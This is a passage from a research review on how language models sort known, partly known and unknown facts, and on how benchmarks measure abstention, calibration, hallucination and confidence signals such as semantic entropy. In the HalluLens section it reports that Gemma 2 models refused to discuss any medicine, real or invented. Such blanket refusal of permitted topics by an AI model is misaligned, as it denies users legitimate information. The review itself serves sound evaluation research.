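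### How sorting goes wrong

Suppose a model knows nothing about a musician and picks evenly among 20 genres. Its chance of naming the right genre at least once in 160 independent attempts is over 99.9%, so the fact would almost never be labelled Unknown. Taking more samples finds more weakly held facts, but it also makes more lucky guesses look like knowledge. In the 2024 data, 45% of questions about an artist's type of music were MaybeKnown and only 3% were HighlyKnown, a pattern that guessing among common genres could produce.

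One remedy is to choose questions that are hard to guess. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Another is to ask the model the same kind of question about invented names and check how often its answers would match the right answers for real subjects, which gives its success rate without knowledge.

Exact matching marks "NYC" wrong if the expected answer is "New York City". When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed the match, 90 were wrong, six were correct but worded differently, and four differed from the expected answer only in level of detail. Simhi and colleagues found one mistaken rejection in 40.

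Abstentions can also distort accuracy scores. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to grade answers and computed accuracy only from those marked right or wrong, leaving out vague replies and refusals. Under that rule, a model that declines seven times and gives one right answer scores 100%. Vague replies and refusals made up less than 5% of their data, but they could be common in a model trained to abstain.

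Whether a model answers a question correctly can depend on the prompt. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Between 4% and 12% of the answers became wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The new prompts also had one solved example instead of three, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

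Calderon and colleagues found that reversing a question affected whether models could answer it, while rewording it had no significant effect. A model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig and still fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it could recall 83% when questions were asked in the original direction and 74% when they were reversed.

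A model can store a fact without being able to produce it when asked. Calderon and colleagues tested what a model had stored by giving it the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. By this test, GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts. Without the passage, it could reliably answer questions about only 62% of them, or 84% when it reasoned before answering. A fact's knowledge level therefore depends on whether the model reasons first.

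A model may encode some facts that it fails to produce even when sampled many times. In *Inside-Out*, three open models each gave 1,000 sampled answers to every question, and on 56% of questions all the answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list and scored all the candidates with a classifier trained on the model's internal state. On 9% of questions, the right answer scored highest even though the model had never produced it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) similarly reports that when a model replies "unsure", the right answer often ranks high among the words it could have produced. Unknown is still the practical label for such facts when deciding whether the model should abstain, because any answer it gave would almost certainly be wrong.

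A model can give the same wrong answer to a question every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error and defines it as a wrong greedy answer with the same meaning as all 15 sampled answers. Sorting questions by how many sampled answers are correct puts these in Unknown, along with questions that get a different wrong answer each time. The two kinds of question need separate labels because disagreement between samples can help detect varying errors but not repeated ones.

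*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) sorts questions by uncertainty instead of correctness. It treats a question as known if the model's response has low entropy, meaning that the model gives most of the probability to a few words. A confident, repeated error would therefore count as knowledge. Entropy is also a confidence signal, so using it to define the groups would make any later test of confidence circular. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) uses both accuracy and uncertainty, which separates confident errors from uncertain ones.

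### Why the sorting samples cannot test calibration

Imagine a model that has exactly a 50% chance of being right on each of 1,600 questions, and always states 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated. A researcher asks each question four times, sorts the questions by the number of right answers, and then measures accuracy in each group. The expected results are:

| Right answers out of four | Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy in the same samples | Accuracy in fresh samples |
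|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 600 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 400 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If the researcher uses the same samples to sort the questions and to measure calibration, the "unknown" group looks overconfident by 50 points and the "known" group looks underconfident by 50. The questions in the two groups differ only by luck in sampling, so measuring with fresh samples removes the whole effect.

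More samples reduce the error. If all chances of success between 0 and 1 were equally common across questions, a model that gave no right answer to a question in n independent samples would answer it correctly on a new attempt 1/(n + 2) of the time. That is 12.5% after six samples and 0.6% after 170.

Even with fresh samples, sorting can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a second model also states 50% on 1,600 questions, but always gets 800 of them right and always gets the other 800 wrong. Like the flat signal described earlier, its confidence is calibrated but does not discriminate. Sorting separates the two halves correctly, and the model's accuracy on fresh samples is 100% in one and 0% in the other. The unknown group therefore looks overconfident by 50 points again.

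That gap is not a calibration error, because calibration does not require confidence to match accuracy when questions are grouped by whether the model answers them correctly. Any calibrated confidence signal that only partly separates the levels of knowledge will tend to look overconfident on unknown facts and underconfident on known ones. Partly known facts can then look best calibrated just because their accuracy is close to the average, which would hide the effect the hypothesis predicts.

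### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison of the categories needs the same mix of questions in each. In the 2024 training data, questions about capitals and about the country something is in or comes from made up 72% of HighlyKnown but only 6% of Unknown. Without matching, differences between categories could largely reflect the difference between questions about countries and questions about birthplaces, schools and record labels. When Gekhman and colleagues built a training set for each category, they therefore used the same number of each kind of question in every set, limited by whichever category had the fewest.

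Questions also need to be sorted separately for each model. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that both models knew only about 64% of the Natural Questions items that at least one of them knew. Sorting should use several prompts, require an answer, and allow reasoning only if the later test does. That test should allow the model to abstain, use newly generated answers, and measure confidence on those same answers.

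A researcher can split the questions about a partly known subject so that none are selected by whether the model answered them correctly. With 20 questions about a politician, for example, the researcher can use ten to estimate how much the model knows about that person and the other ten to test whether it abstains well. Calibration on the second ten is then a fair measure, because the model's answers to those questions played no part in selecting them. Repeating the split at random several times would make the result depend less on how the questions happened to be divided.

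Sorting by correctness is unavoidable for partly known facts, so the comparison should be based on the model's decisions to answer or abstain. A researcher can estimate the chance q that an answer is right from fresh samples, and get the threshold t from the scoring rule. The researcher can then count how often the model answers when q is below t or abstains when q is above it, and how many points those mistakes lose. Reporting both numbers prevents many mistakes near the threshold, which lose few points, from looking worse than a few confident fabrications. AUROC within a single level is a poor substitute because it can depend on very few right answers. For example, if 1% of answers to 1,000 Unknown questions are right, it depends on ten.

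## Comparing errors on known, partly known and unknown subjects

If partial knowledge makes abstention hard, models should misjudge when to answer most often on subjects they partly know. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting evidence on this prediction. In one, models seem to fabricate more about moderately well-known places than about famous or obscure ones. In another, models score lowest on obscure facts that they sometimes know. However, models make fewer errors about real news events when the events are better known, and some models readily describe things that do not exist. All four tests are indirect, because none sorted facts by asking each model the same question many times.

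### How errors could peak in the middle

Suppose a model knows a share p of the facts on a subject and declines a share a of the questions it cannot answer. If it gets the rest of those questions wrong, its false answers make up this share of all questions:

(1 − p)(1 − a)

As p rises, the first factor shrinks because the model has fewer facts left to get wrong. False answers can become more common only if the second factor grows enough to outweigh this, which means the model must become much more likely to attempt questions it cannot answer correctly.

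For example, a model might decline 90% of questions on a subject it knows nothing about and give false answers to the other 10%. On a subject it half knows, it will give more false answers if it answers more than 20% of the questions about the missing facts. That could easily happen if a familiar name makes it more likely to answer. But a model that gives false answers to 60% of questions on an unknown subject cannot do worse on a half-known one, because it lacks the facts for only 50% of the questions.

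Models also err by declining questions they could have answered. If a model declines a share d of the questions it could answer, that adds p × d to its mistakes. This cannot happen on a wholly unknown subject, so counting these mistakes makes partly known subjects look worse. The four benchmarks mostly measure false answers, since finding d would require knowing which declined questions the model could have answered.

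### Names of things that do not exist

A model should always decline to describe something that does not exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 invented names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and what date and place went with it. A second model judged whether each reply abstained, and they counted every reply that failed to abstain as a hallucination.

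Hallucination rates varied widely among six small open models. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated in 73.3% of its replies, Mistral 7B in 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 7B in 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. If these rates carry over to real subjects that the models know nothing about, Gemma's false answers cannot be more common on partly known subjects than on unknown ones. Llama's false answers could be more common on partly known subjects, as long as it answered about 15% of the questions about missing facts. The hypothesis may therefore hold for only some models.

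Invented names are still partly familiar to a model, though. A model has learned about Melbourne and about short film festivals, even if this festival does not exist. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma described a train disaster in North Tarrytown, New York. If familiar parts cause models to invent the rest, high hallucination rates on these names would support the idea that partial familiarity is dangerous.

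*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, shows how much the result depends on the kind of name. It swapped words between real names to make non-existent medicines, animals, plants and bacteria. GPT-4o treated 22% of the medicines as real, 68% of the animals, 82% of the plants and 91% of the bacteria. Llama 3.1 405B stayed between 9% and 14% for all four. The Gemma 2 models accepted no invented medicines, but only because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not. All thirteen models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but Gemma's result shows that a model can have a low error rate on unknown things without recognising them as unknown.

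The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. In Jung and Gonen's test, the open reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, set to reason briefly, wrongly accepted 4% of invented terms when asked whether they existed. When asked where the terms originated, which presupposes that they exist, it hallucinated in 73% of its completed answers. The model had enough information to reject most of these terms, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar gap on invented terms, hallucinating on 3% of questions about existence and 35% of questions about meaning. On invented events, works and places, however, its hallucination rate was about 29% for both kinds of question.

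Training a model further in one field should give it more knowledge of that field, so specialised models offer another rough test. Jung and Gonen compared three of them with the general models they came from, using invented terms from the specialist's own field:

| Field | General model | Hallucination rate | Specialised model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
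| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

In two of the three pairs, the specialised model fabricated more. The hypothesis would predict this if the extra training raised a model from very little knowledge to partial knowledge. But the extra training may also have weakened the model's tendency to decline, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Hallucination did not change consistently with model size either. In the Qwen 3 family, it mostly fell as size rose from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion.

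Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts, both rare (at most 15 occurrences in the text collection) and common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.76 with those on rare names and at 0.32 with those on common ones. They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones. The correlation shows that a model which often declines invented names tends to decline rare ones too, but the two rates could still be far apart. If models declined invented names exactly twice as often as rare ones in every combination, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The comparison also counts abstentions without checking whether the models' other answers about rare concepts were right, so it doesn't measure how well they chose when to abstain.

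Even a reply that declines to describe an invented thing can contain fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 11 included false claims about something related. For example, a reply from Qwen 3 8B correctly cast doubt on the invented Delta Air train crash but then included a false claim about a Delta plane delayed by a derailment in 2017. A benchmark that labels each reply only as an abstention or an answer will miss these errors.

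### Invented businesses in more and less familiar places

Bang and colleagues came closest to testing whether errors peak on partly known subjects. They had language models make up names for businesses in real cities and events in real countries, then ran web searches to check that the names did not exist. For example, they asked models for information about an invented Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. They sorted the places into three groups by how often the place names appear in a large collection of digitised books, and measured how often models treated the invented business or event as real, which they call the false acceptance rate.

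Every business and event was invented, so the models had no facts to recall about them, and only the models' familiarity with the place varied. In the terms used above, p stayed at zero while a could change. This is a good test of whether a familiar place makes a model less willing to decline to answer.

The paper's two descriptions of this result conflict. In the main text, Bang and colleagues write that false acceptance was lowest for places of middling frequency, but then explain why models would refuse less and hallucinate more about those places. In the appendix, they give the same explanation but describe their chart as showing the highest rate in the middle group, so "lowest" is probably a slip. In neither passage do they give the rates for the three groups or say whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, so readers cannot tell how big the peak is.

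The explanation is that a model can recognise that it knows little about an obscure place, and knows enough about a famous one to spot an invented name. The claim about famous places is doubtful, because a model can know a great deal about Hong Kong without having a complete list of its bookstores. A model might instead be more cautious about famous cities because it has seen many similar names there, or the invented names for some places might have sounded less plausible.

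The averages also combine very different models. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 2% of all the invented businesses, events and product brands as real, GPT-4o 19% and Mistral 7B 78%, so a peak in the average could come from a few models. Since all of these models are from 2024 or earlier, the result is a reason to repeat the experiment on current models and publish the rate for each model and group.

### Real subjects, from obscure to famous

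Another part of *HalluLens* uses 5,000 short questions that have answers, which Bang and colleagues generated from Wikipedia pages. They divided the questions into ten levels of difficulty, using the links between pages to estimate how prominent each subject was. Models generally refused more often on the least prominent subjects, and most models were also wrong more often on those subjects when they did answer. Bang and colleagues report no peak in errors at the middle levels.

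Two models show how differently this can work out over the whole set:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% |

GPT-4o rarely declined at any level, so it gave more false answers where it knew less. The share of Llama's answers that were wrong stayed fairly steady from the hardest level to the easiest, while the share of questions it got right rose. A model that kept to one confidence threshold might produce a similar pattern, declining more questions on unfamiliar subjects but being about as reliable on those it answered. That would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for Llama. However, Llama may have declined many questions it could have answered correctly, since it declined more than half and the benchmark does not show how many of those it knew.

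*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Li and Shi asked each of 36 models what it knew about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other subjects, and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. A judging model counted a subject as recognised only if the reply contained at least one specific, true fact that the question had not given away. Their measure, NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that recognise a name.

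The models refused mostly on names that few of them recognised, such as the engineers credited in the DeepSeek-V3 report, who had an average recognition rate of only 10%. They rarely refused on groups of names that almost every model recognised. This is consistent with the hypothesis's claim that abstaining is easier on unknown subjects, although the models also had explicit permission to reply "unknown". Some models never did so and wrote a confident biography for every name.

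Li and Shi's most detailed figures cover 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, sorted into ten groups by how many people viewed the event's Wikipedia page in its first year. Combining the ten groups into three gives the following averages:

| Events | Recognised | Refused | Neither | Refusals as a share of unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed three tenths | 63% | 12% | 25% | 32% |
| Middle four tenths | 78% | 6% | 17% | 26% |
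| Most viewed three tenths | 93% | 1% | 6% | about 15% |

The "neither" column gives the share of replies in which a model attempted an answer but stated no fact that the judge could credit, whether the reply was vague or a confident fabrication. This share falls steadily as events become better known, so it has no peak in the middle. It also could not have risen between the first two rows. Models failed to recognise about 22% of the middle events, so even if they had attempted an answer every time, the share would have been below the 25% for the least viewed events.

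The last column, by contrast, shows that when models did not recognise an event, they refused about a third of the time if few people had viewed its page, but only about 15% of the time if many had. Refusals on the most viewed events were so rare that rounding makes the 15% figure imprecise. This pattern is consistent with the idea that a familiar subject makes a model less willing to admit that it lacks the facts. But the models that fail to recognise the best-known events are probably the weaker ones, and they may refuse less often on every subject. Comparing refusals within each model would show which explanation is right.

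Most models recognised even the least viewed of these events, so the table covers partly known and well-known subjects but leaves out those that models know nothing about. It also misses replies that mix true and false details, which is the mistake one would expect on a partly known subject. A reply needs only one true fact to count as recognition, so a model could name the winner of an election correctly, invent the vote totals and still pass.

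In a separate experiment, Li and Shi tested more directly whether fame misleads models. They gave 3,350 pairs of names to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each model which name it knew more about. The models could also reply that they knew both equally well or recognised neither. Li and Shi then used each model's earlier replies to decide which names it really knew.

When a model knew only one name in a pair, it picked that name 63% to 74% of the time and the unknown name 9% to 14% of the time. When the unknown name was the more famous of the two, models picked it in at most 9% of cases, though they should have picked it often if fame produced false confidence. They said that they recognised neither name in 35% to 64% of these cases, compared with 10% to 20% when the known name was more famous. Each model had only 14 to 69 pairs in which the unknown name was more famous,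 so the percentages for those pairs are rough. Choosing between two names is also easier than judging whether one knows a particular fact about a person whose name is familiar.

### Obscure facts compared with missing ones

The strongest apparent support from recent models comes from a benchmark called EHQ-3000. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested fourteen models, including Claude 5 Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini, on 750 questions of each of four kinds:

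- questions about invented people, places, organisations, concepts and works
- questions about events after the model's training data ended
- questions about true but very obscure facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer

Of these groups, obscure facts are the closest to partly known ones. Models gave a correct answer without hedging in 23.6% of their replies to questions about obscure facts, compared with 4.8% for recent events and none for the other two groups, where no correct answer was possible. Models also scored lowest on obscure facts, with an average of 0.395, and highest on questions about documents, with an average of 0.679. On invented things, individual models' scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.932.

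It would be wrong to read these scores as abstention rates. The score combines three numbers: the share of replies that abstain or hedge (R), the share that are anything other than an unhedged false answer (F), and a measure of calibration (C). Şenol and colleagues weight them as

score = 0.30 R + 0.45 F + 0.25 C

An abstention counts towards both R and F, so it scores 0.75. A correct, unhedged answer counts only towards F and scores 0.45. This penalises a model for correctly answering an obscure question instead of abstaining. If correct answers had scored as much as abstentions, the average for obscure facts would have been about 0.47. That is still well below 0.679, so the scoring rule explains only part of the gap.

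Working the formula backwards also separates abstention from calibration. Since C must lie between 0 and 1, models abstained or hedged on somewhere between 5% and 39% of the obscure questions, and gave unhedged false answers to somewhere between 38% and 71%. Over all four kinds of question, they abstained or hedged on an average of 53% and gave unhedged false answers to 40%. So models abstained or hedged less often on obscure questions than on questions in general.

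Some of that difference is appropriate, because the models answered some of the questions correctly. A fairer comparison leaves those questions out. Models abstained or hedged on at most about half of the remaining obscure questions, compared with 57% of all remaining questions. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the document questions raise the overall figure. In those, a visible mark showed where the researchers had removed the answer, which made its absence unusually easy to notice. If the document questions are excluded, the published averages are too imprecise to show whether models declined questions about obscure facts less reliably than questions about invented things.

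Apart from the document questions, the four groups also lack matching questions that a model should be able to answer. For 259 of the documents, the researchers put the missing answer back. Models declined 96.6% of the time when the answer was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there, so they were not refusing everything. Without a similar check for invented things and obscure facts, a model could score well on both by declining almost every question about an unfamiliar name, including many it could answer.

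This general caution seems to matter a lot. Models that did well on invented things also tended to do well on obscure facts, with a correlation of 0.91. If partial knowledge required a separate skill, we might expect some models to do well on invented things but badly on obscure facts. The correlation can't rule out such a skill, because there were only fourteen models and the score favours abstention in both groups. But it does show that comparing models mostly reveals how cautious each one is, so testing the hypothesis requires comparing different knowledge levels within the same model.

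Labelling errors add further uncertainty. Şenol and colleagues used a rule-based program to classify each reply as an abstention, a hedge or an answer. People who labelled a sample of 560 replies found about 14 percentage points more abstentions and hedges than the program had. The models may therefore have been more cautious than the published figures imply. The program's errors also differed between model families.

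### Overconfidence where accuracy is lowest

Calibration differs from abstention, since a model may decline often and still be badly overconfident when it answers. In EHQ-3000, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of questions and scored 0.58 for calibration (1 minus expected calibration error). GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28% but was slightly better calibrated, at 0.63. Across the fourteen models, the correlation between the rate of abstaining or hedging and the calibration score was 0.33, with an uncertainty range from −0.20 to 0.67.

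Şenol and colleagues measured calibration only on unhedged answers, which kept misleading confidence scores from abstentions out of the results. They had told models to report a confidence of 0 when giving no answer, but models did so on anywhere from 7% to 80% of their abstentions, depending on the model. Some models often reported 0.95 or more, probably as a measure of confidence in the decision to decline. Treating that number as confidence in an answer would make a sensible abstention look like extreme overconfidence.

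Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that people who did worst on a test overestimated their performance the most, which psychologists now call the Dunning-Kruger effect. If language models behave similarly, they will be most overconfident on the subjects they know least about, with partly known subjects in between. That would conflict with the idea that overconfidence peaks on partly known subjects.

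Part of this pattern follows from how researchers measure overconfidence, which is usually average confidence minus accuracy. A model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident by 60 points on a subject where it is right 20% of the time, by 30 points where it is right half the time, and not at all where it is right 80% of the time. It seems to have the least insight where it knows least, yet it has no insight anywhere. More generally, if average confidence rises in a straight line with accuracy,

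confidence = c + b × accuracy

then overconfidence is c + (b − 1) × accuracy. It falls as accuracy rises whenever b is less than 1, that is, whenever confidence changes by less than accuracy does. A Dunning-Kruger pattern may therefore mean only that the model's confidence responds too weakly to its knowledge.

The limits of the accuracy scale also produce the same tendency. When accuracy is 0%, a model can be overconfident but never underconfident, and at 100% the reverse is true. For example, no answer to the EHQ-3000 questions about invented things can be correct, so any confidence in an answer counts as overconfidence.

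Small samples can create the pattern even in a perfectly calibrated model, because the lowest scores are partly bad luck. Sorting samples cannot test calibration for the same reason. Suppose the model's true accuracy averages 50% and typically varies by about 10 points from subject to subject. With 25 questions on each subject, luck also moves the measured accuracy by about 10 points. On subjects where the model scored 30%, its true accuracy will average about 40%, so a calibrated model will look overconfident by 10 points.

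This last problem almost disappears with 2,500 questions per subject, because chance then changes the measured accuracy by only about one point. Splitting each subject's questions in half, as described earlier, also avoids it. If the pattern remains after both precautions, the model's confidence is too high on subjects it knows little about, and users should trust that confidence less on those subjects.

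Even so, a severely overconfident model may choose well which questions to answer. On an unfamiliar subject, its confidence could be far too high but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, like the inflated signal described earlier. Its confidence on a half-known subject could be perfectly calibrated but the same for every question, like the flat signal, which would leave the model no basis for choosing which questions to decline.

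## Getting a confidence signal, and how model size and training change it

Researchers usually compute a confidence signal from the model's output, and every method misses some errors. Several methods easily detect a partly known fact but miss an error that the model repeats on every attempt. The quality of the signal also depends on the model's size and training.

### Computing a signal from the output

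The probability of an exact answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in it. In the earlier example of Ilse Marwick, the invented painter born in Graz, if the model writes "Gr" with a probability of 0.30 and then "az" with a probability of 0.98, the probability of the answer "Graz" is about 0.29.

Long answers get low probabilities even when the model is sure of them, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. A common correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which turns 0.29 into 0.54 for "Graz". The corrected number is no longer the chance of producing the answer, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that the correction has little theoretical justification. A model also divides its probability among different wordings, so "Graz" and "She was born in Graz" each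 get only a share of it, although they mean the same thing. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the model only has to write one letter.

Another method is to ask the model to check its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer, showed it to the model together with the question, and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model gave to "(A)" as the confidence signal and called it P(True). P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated without solved examples in the prompt, but became reasonably well calibrated with 20. On tasks with short answers, it also improved when the model was shown five sampled answers before judging one of them.

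Models tend to find their own answers plausible, which weakens this check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

A system can save computation by estimating whether the model knows an answer before generating one. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce this estimate, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If nine of the 30 answers about Marwick were right, the training data would contain nine copies of the question labelled "I know" and 21 labelled "I don't know". The best estimate for that question is 9/30, so P(IK) predicts the share of attempts that will be right.

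P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

Chen and colleagues get a similar estimate without training. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and read the probability of "Yes", without having it generate any text. They also tried averaging this probability over the model's layers and the tokens of the question, with most of the weight on the last layer and token. On trivia questions with the small model Phi-3, both versions had an AUROC of about 0.65.

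The simplest method is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. This works with any chatbot, but the percentages are often coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their estimates on one test. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61%. Developers can also train a model directly on the percentages it states. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a penalty based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a model is right two times in three, stating 67% gives it the lowest average penalty.

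Words such as "probably" are harder to interpret. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) asked models to describe given probability distributions in words, and GPT-5.4 used the same narrow range of moderate expressions whatever the odds. A model that describes very different odds with the same few words is unlikely to convey its own uncertainty precisely, although the study did not test the model's confidence in its own answers.

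### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
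2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probability p(c) of the answers in each group c, and compute the entropy of the groups.

The formula is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

If a developer does not reveal token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can take their place. Suppose a model gives these ten answers about Marwick's birthplace:

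| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Vienna" | 4 | Vienna |
| "She was born in Vienna" | 2 | Vienna |
| "Graz" | 2 | Graz |
| "It was Graz" | 1 | Graz |
| "Linz" | 1 | Linz |

The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

Counting each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 1.47 and make the model look more uncertain than it is. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different cities would give ln 10, or 2.30.

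Farquhar and colleagues compared methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for P(True). The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

The grouping step can also fail. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and overestimated the model's uncertainty. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

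### Partly known facts and repeated errors

Semantic entropy suits partly known facts because a model's answers about them vary. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a closely related wrong one. Even someone who does not know the right answer can tell from this variation that the model is unreliable on the question.

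Semantic entropy does not show which attempt was right, because it gives every answer to a question the same score. Abstaining on the Marwick question would therefore discard the three right answers along with the seven wrong ones. The share of samples that agree with an answer does vary between answers, but here it is higher for Vienna (0.6) than for the right answer, Graz (0.3). Agreement points towards the right answer only when that answer is the most common one.

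Entropy also doesn't measure whether a model is usually right or usually wrong. If the correct answer is Graz, a model that answers Graz nine times in ten and Vienna once has a semantic entropy of 0.33, the same as a model that answers Vienna nine times and Graz once. The entropy is zero if the model always answers Vienna, just as it is if the model always answers Graz.

The other signals behave differently in these two situations. The table gives what one would expect from how each signal works:

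| Signal | Partly known fact | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Moderate, and higher for the more common answer | High |
| P(True) | Can differ between right and wrong answers | High, unless the model rejects its usual answer on review |
| P(IK) | Near the share of attempts that are right | Low, if training taught it to recognise such questions |
| Stated confidence | Often too high | Often too high |
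| Semantic entropy | Raised, and equal for all answers | Zero, as for a known fact |

P(IK) has an advantage on repeated errors because its training labels depend on whether answers were right, not whether they agreed with each other. It can learn that a model tends to be wrong about topics such as the birthplaces of minor painters, even if the model gives the same answer every time it is asked about a particular painter.

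Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, tested several methods on 500 questions that a model had repeatedly answered with the same wrong answer. They counted how many of these each method classed as beyond the model's knowledge:

| Method | Questions caught |
|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.0% |
| Total entropy of the answer's tokens | 32.8% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 67.5% |
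| GRADE | 72.6% |

Wang and colleagues' method, GRADE, calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make its own answer more probable. For each layer, it estimates how many independent directions this change has and divides that by a similar count for the model's internal activity. A small neural network, trained on questions the model had answered correctly or incorrectly, turns these ratios into a prediction.

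Agreement scored zero because Wang and colleagues chose questions on which all the samples agreed. The other percentages are hard to interpret because every answer in the set was wrong, so a method that rejected every question would have scored 100%. Without any consistently right answers, the test can't show how often each method rejects a right answer by mistake. GRADE does not reject everything, because it was 83% accurate with Llama 3.1 8B on a mixed set of questions that people had typed into Google. But it could still reject many confident answers that are right.

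Agreement between samples is still useful when some errors repeat. On the same question set, it had an AUROC of 0.83, not far below GRADE's 0.89. A signal can miss every repeated error and still rank answers well if most errors vary between samples.

These AUROC values provide little evidence about partly known facts, because Wang and colleagues left out most such facts. They sampled several answers to each question and dropped the questions the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time (40% to 60% for one set of maths problems). This removed 8% to 23% of the questions, depending on the set, and left those where a method can most easily separate knowledge from ignorance.

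The comparison also qualifies the hypothesis. With a signal based on repeated sampling, a partly known fact is easier to detect than a false answer the model always gives, though abstaining on partly known facts still gives up some right answers. Such a signal is least reliable on questions where the model has no knowledge of the answer but always gives the same one.

### What improves with size

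Kadavath and colleagues measured how these signals change with scale in four pretrained Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Calibration on lettered multiple-choice questions improved with size in almost every case. P(True) also became more useful. Answers that scored above 50% were more accurate than answers in general, and this gap widened as the models grew.

When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Solved examples in the prompt did not fix this. Choosing "none of the above" resembles abstaining because the model must reject every available answer instead of comparing them. A model that is well calibrated between given options may therefore still abstain poorly.

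P(IK) transferred unevenly to new subjects. The researchers trained it on trivia alone, then on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming together. For the largest model, its AUROC was:

| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
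| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia taught the models to separate easy arithmetic from hard, but helped little on story completion. Larger models transferred better, though even the largest were often poorly calibrated on new subjects. Most models were underconfident on these subjects, and on story completion P(IK) was low for every question, so a fixed threshold would have rejected nearly all of them. Broader training did not reliably fix the poor calibration. On maths word problems, which were in neither the trivia training nor the broader training, it turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

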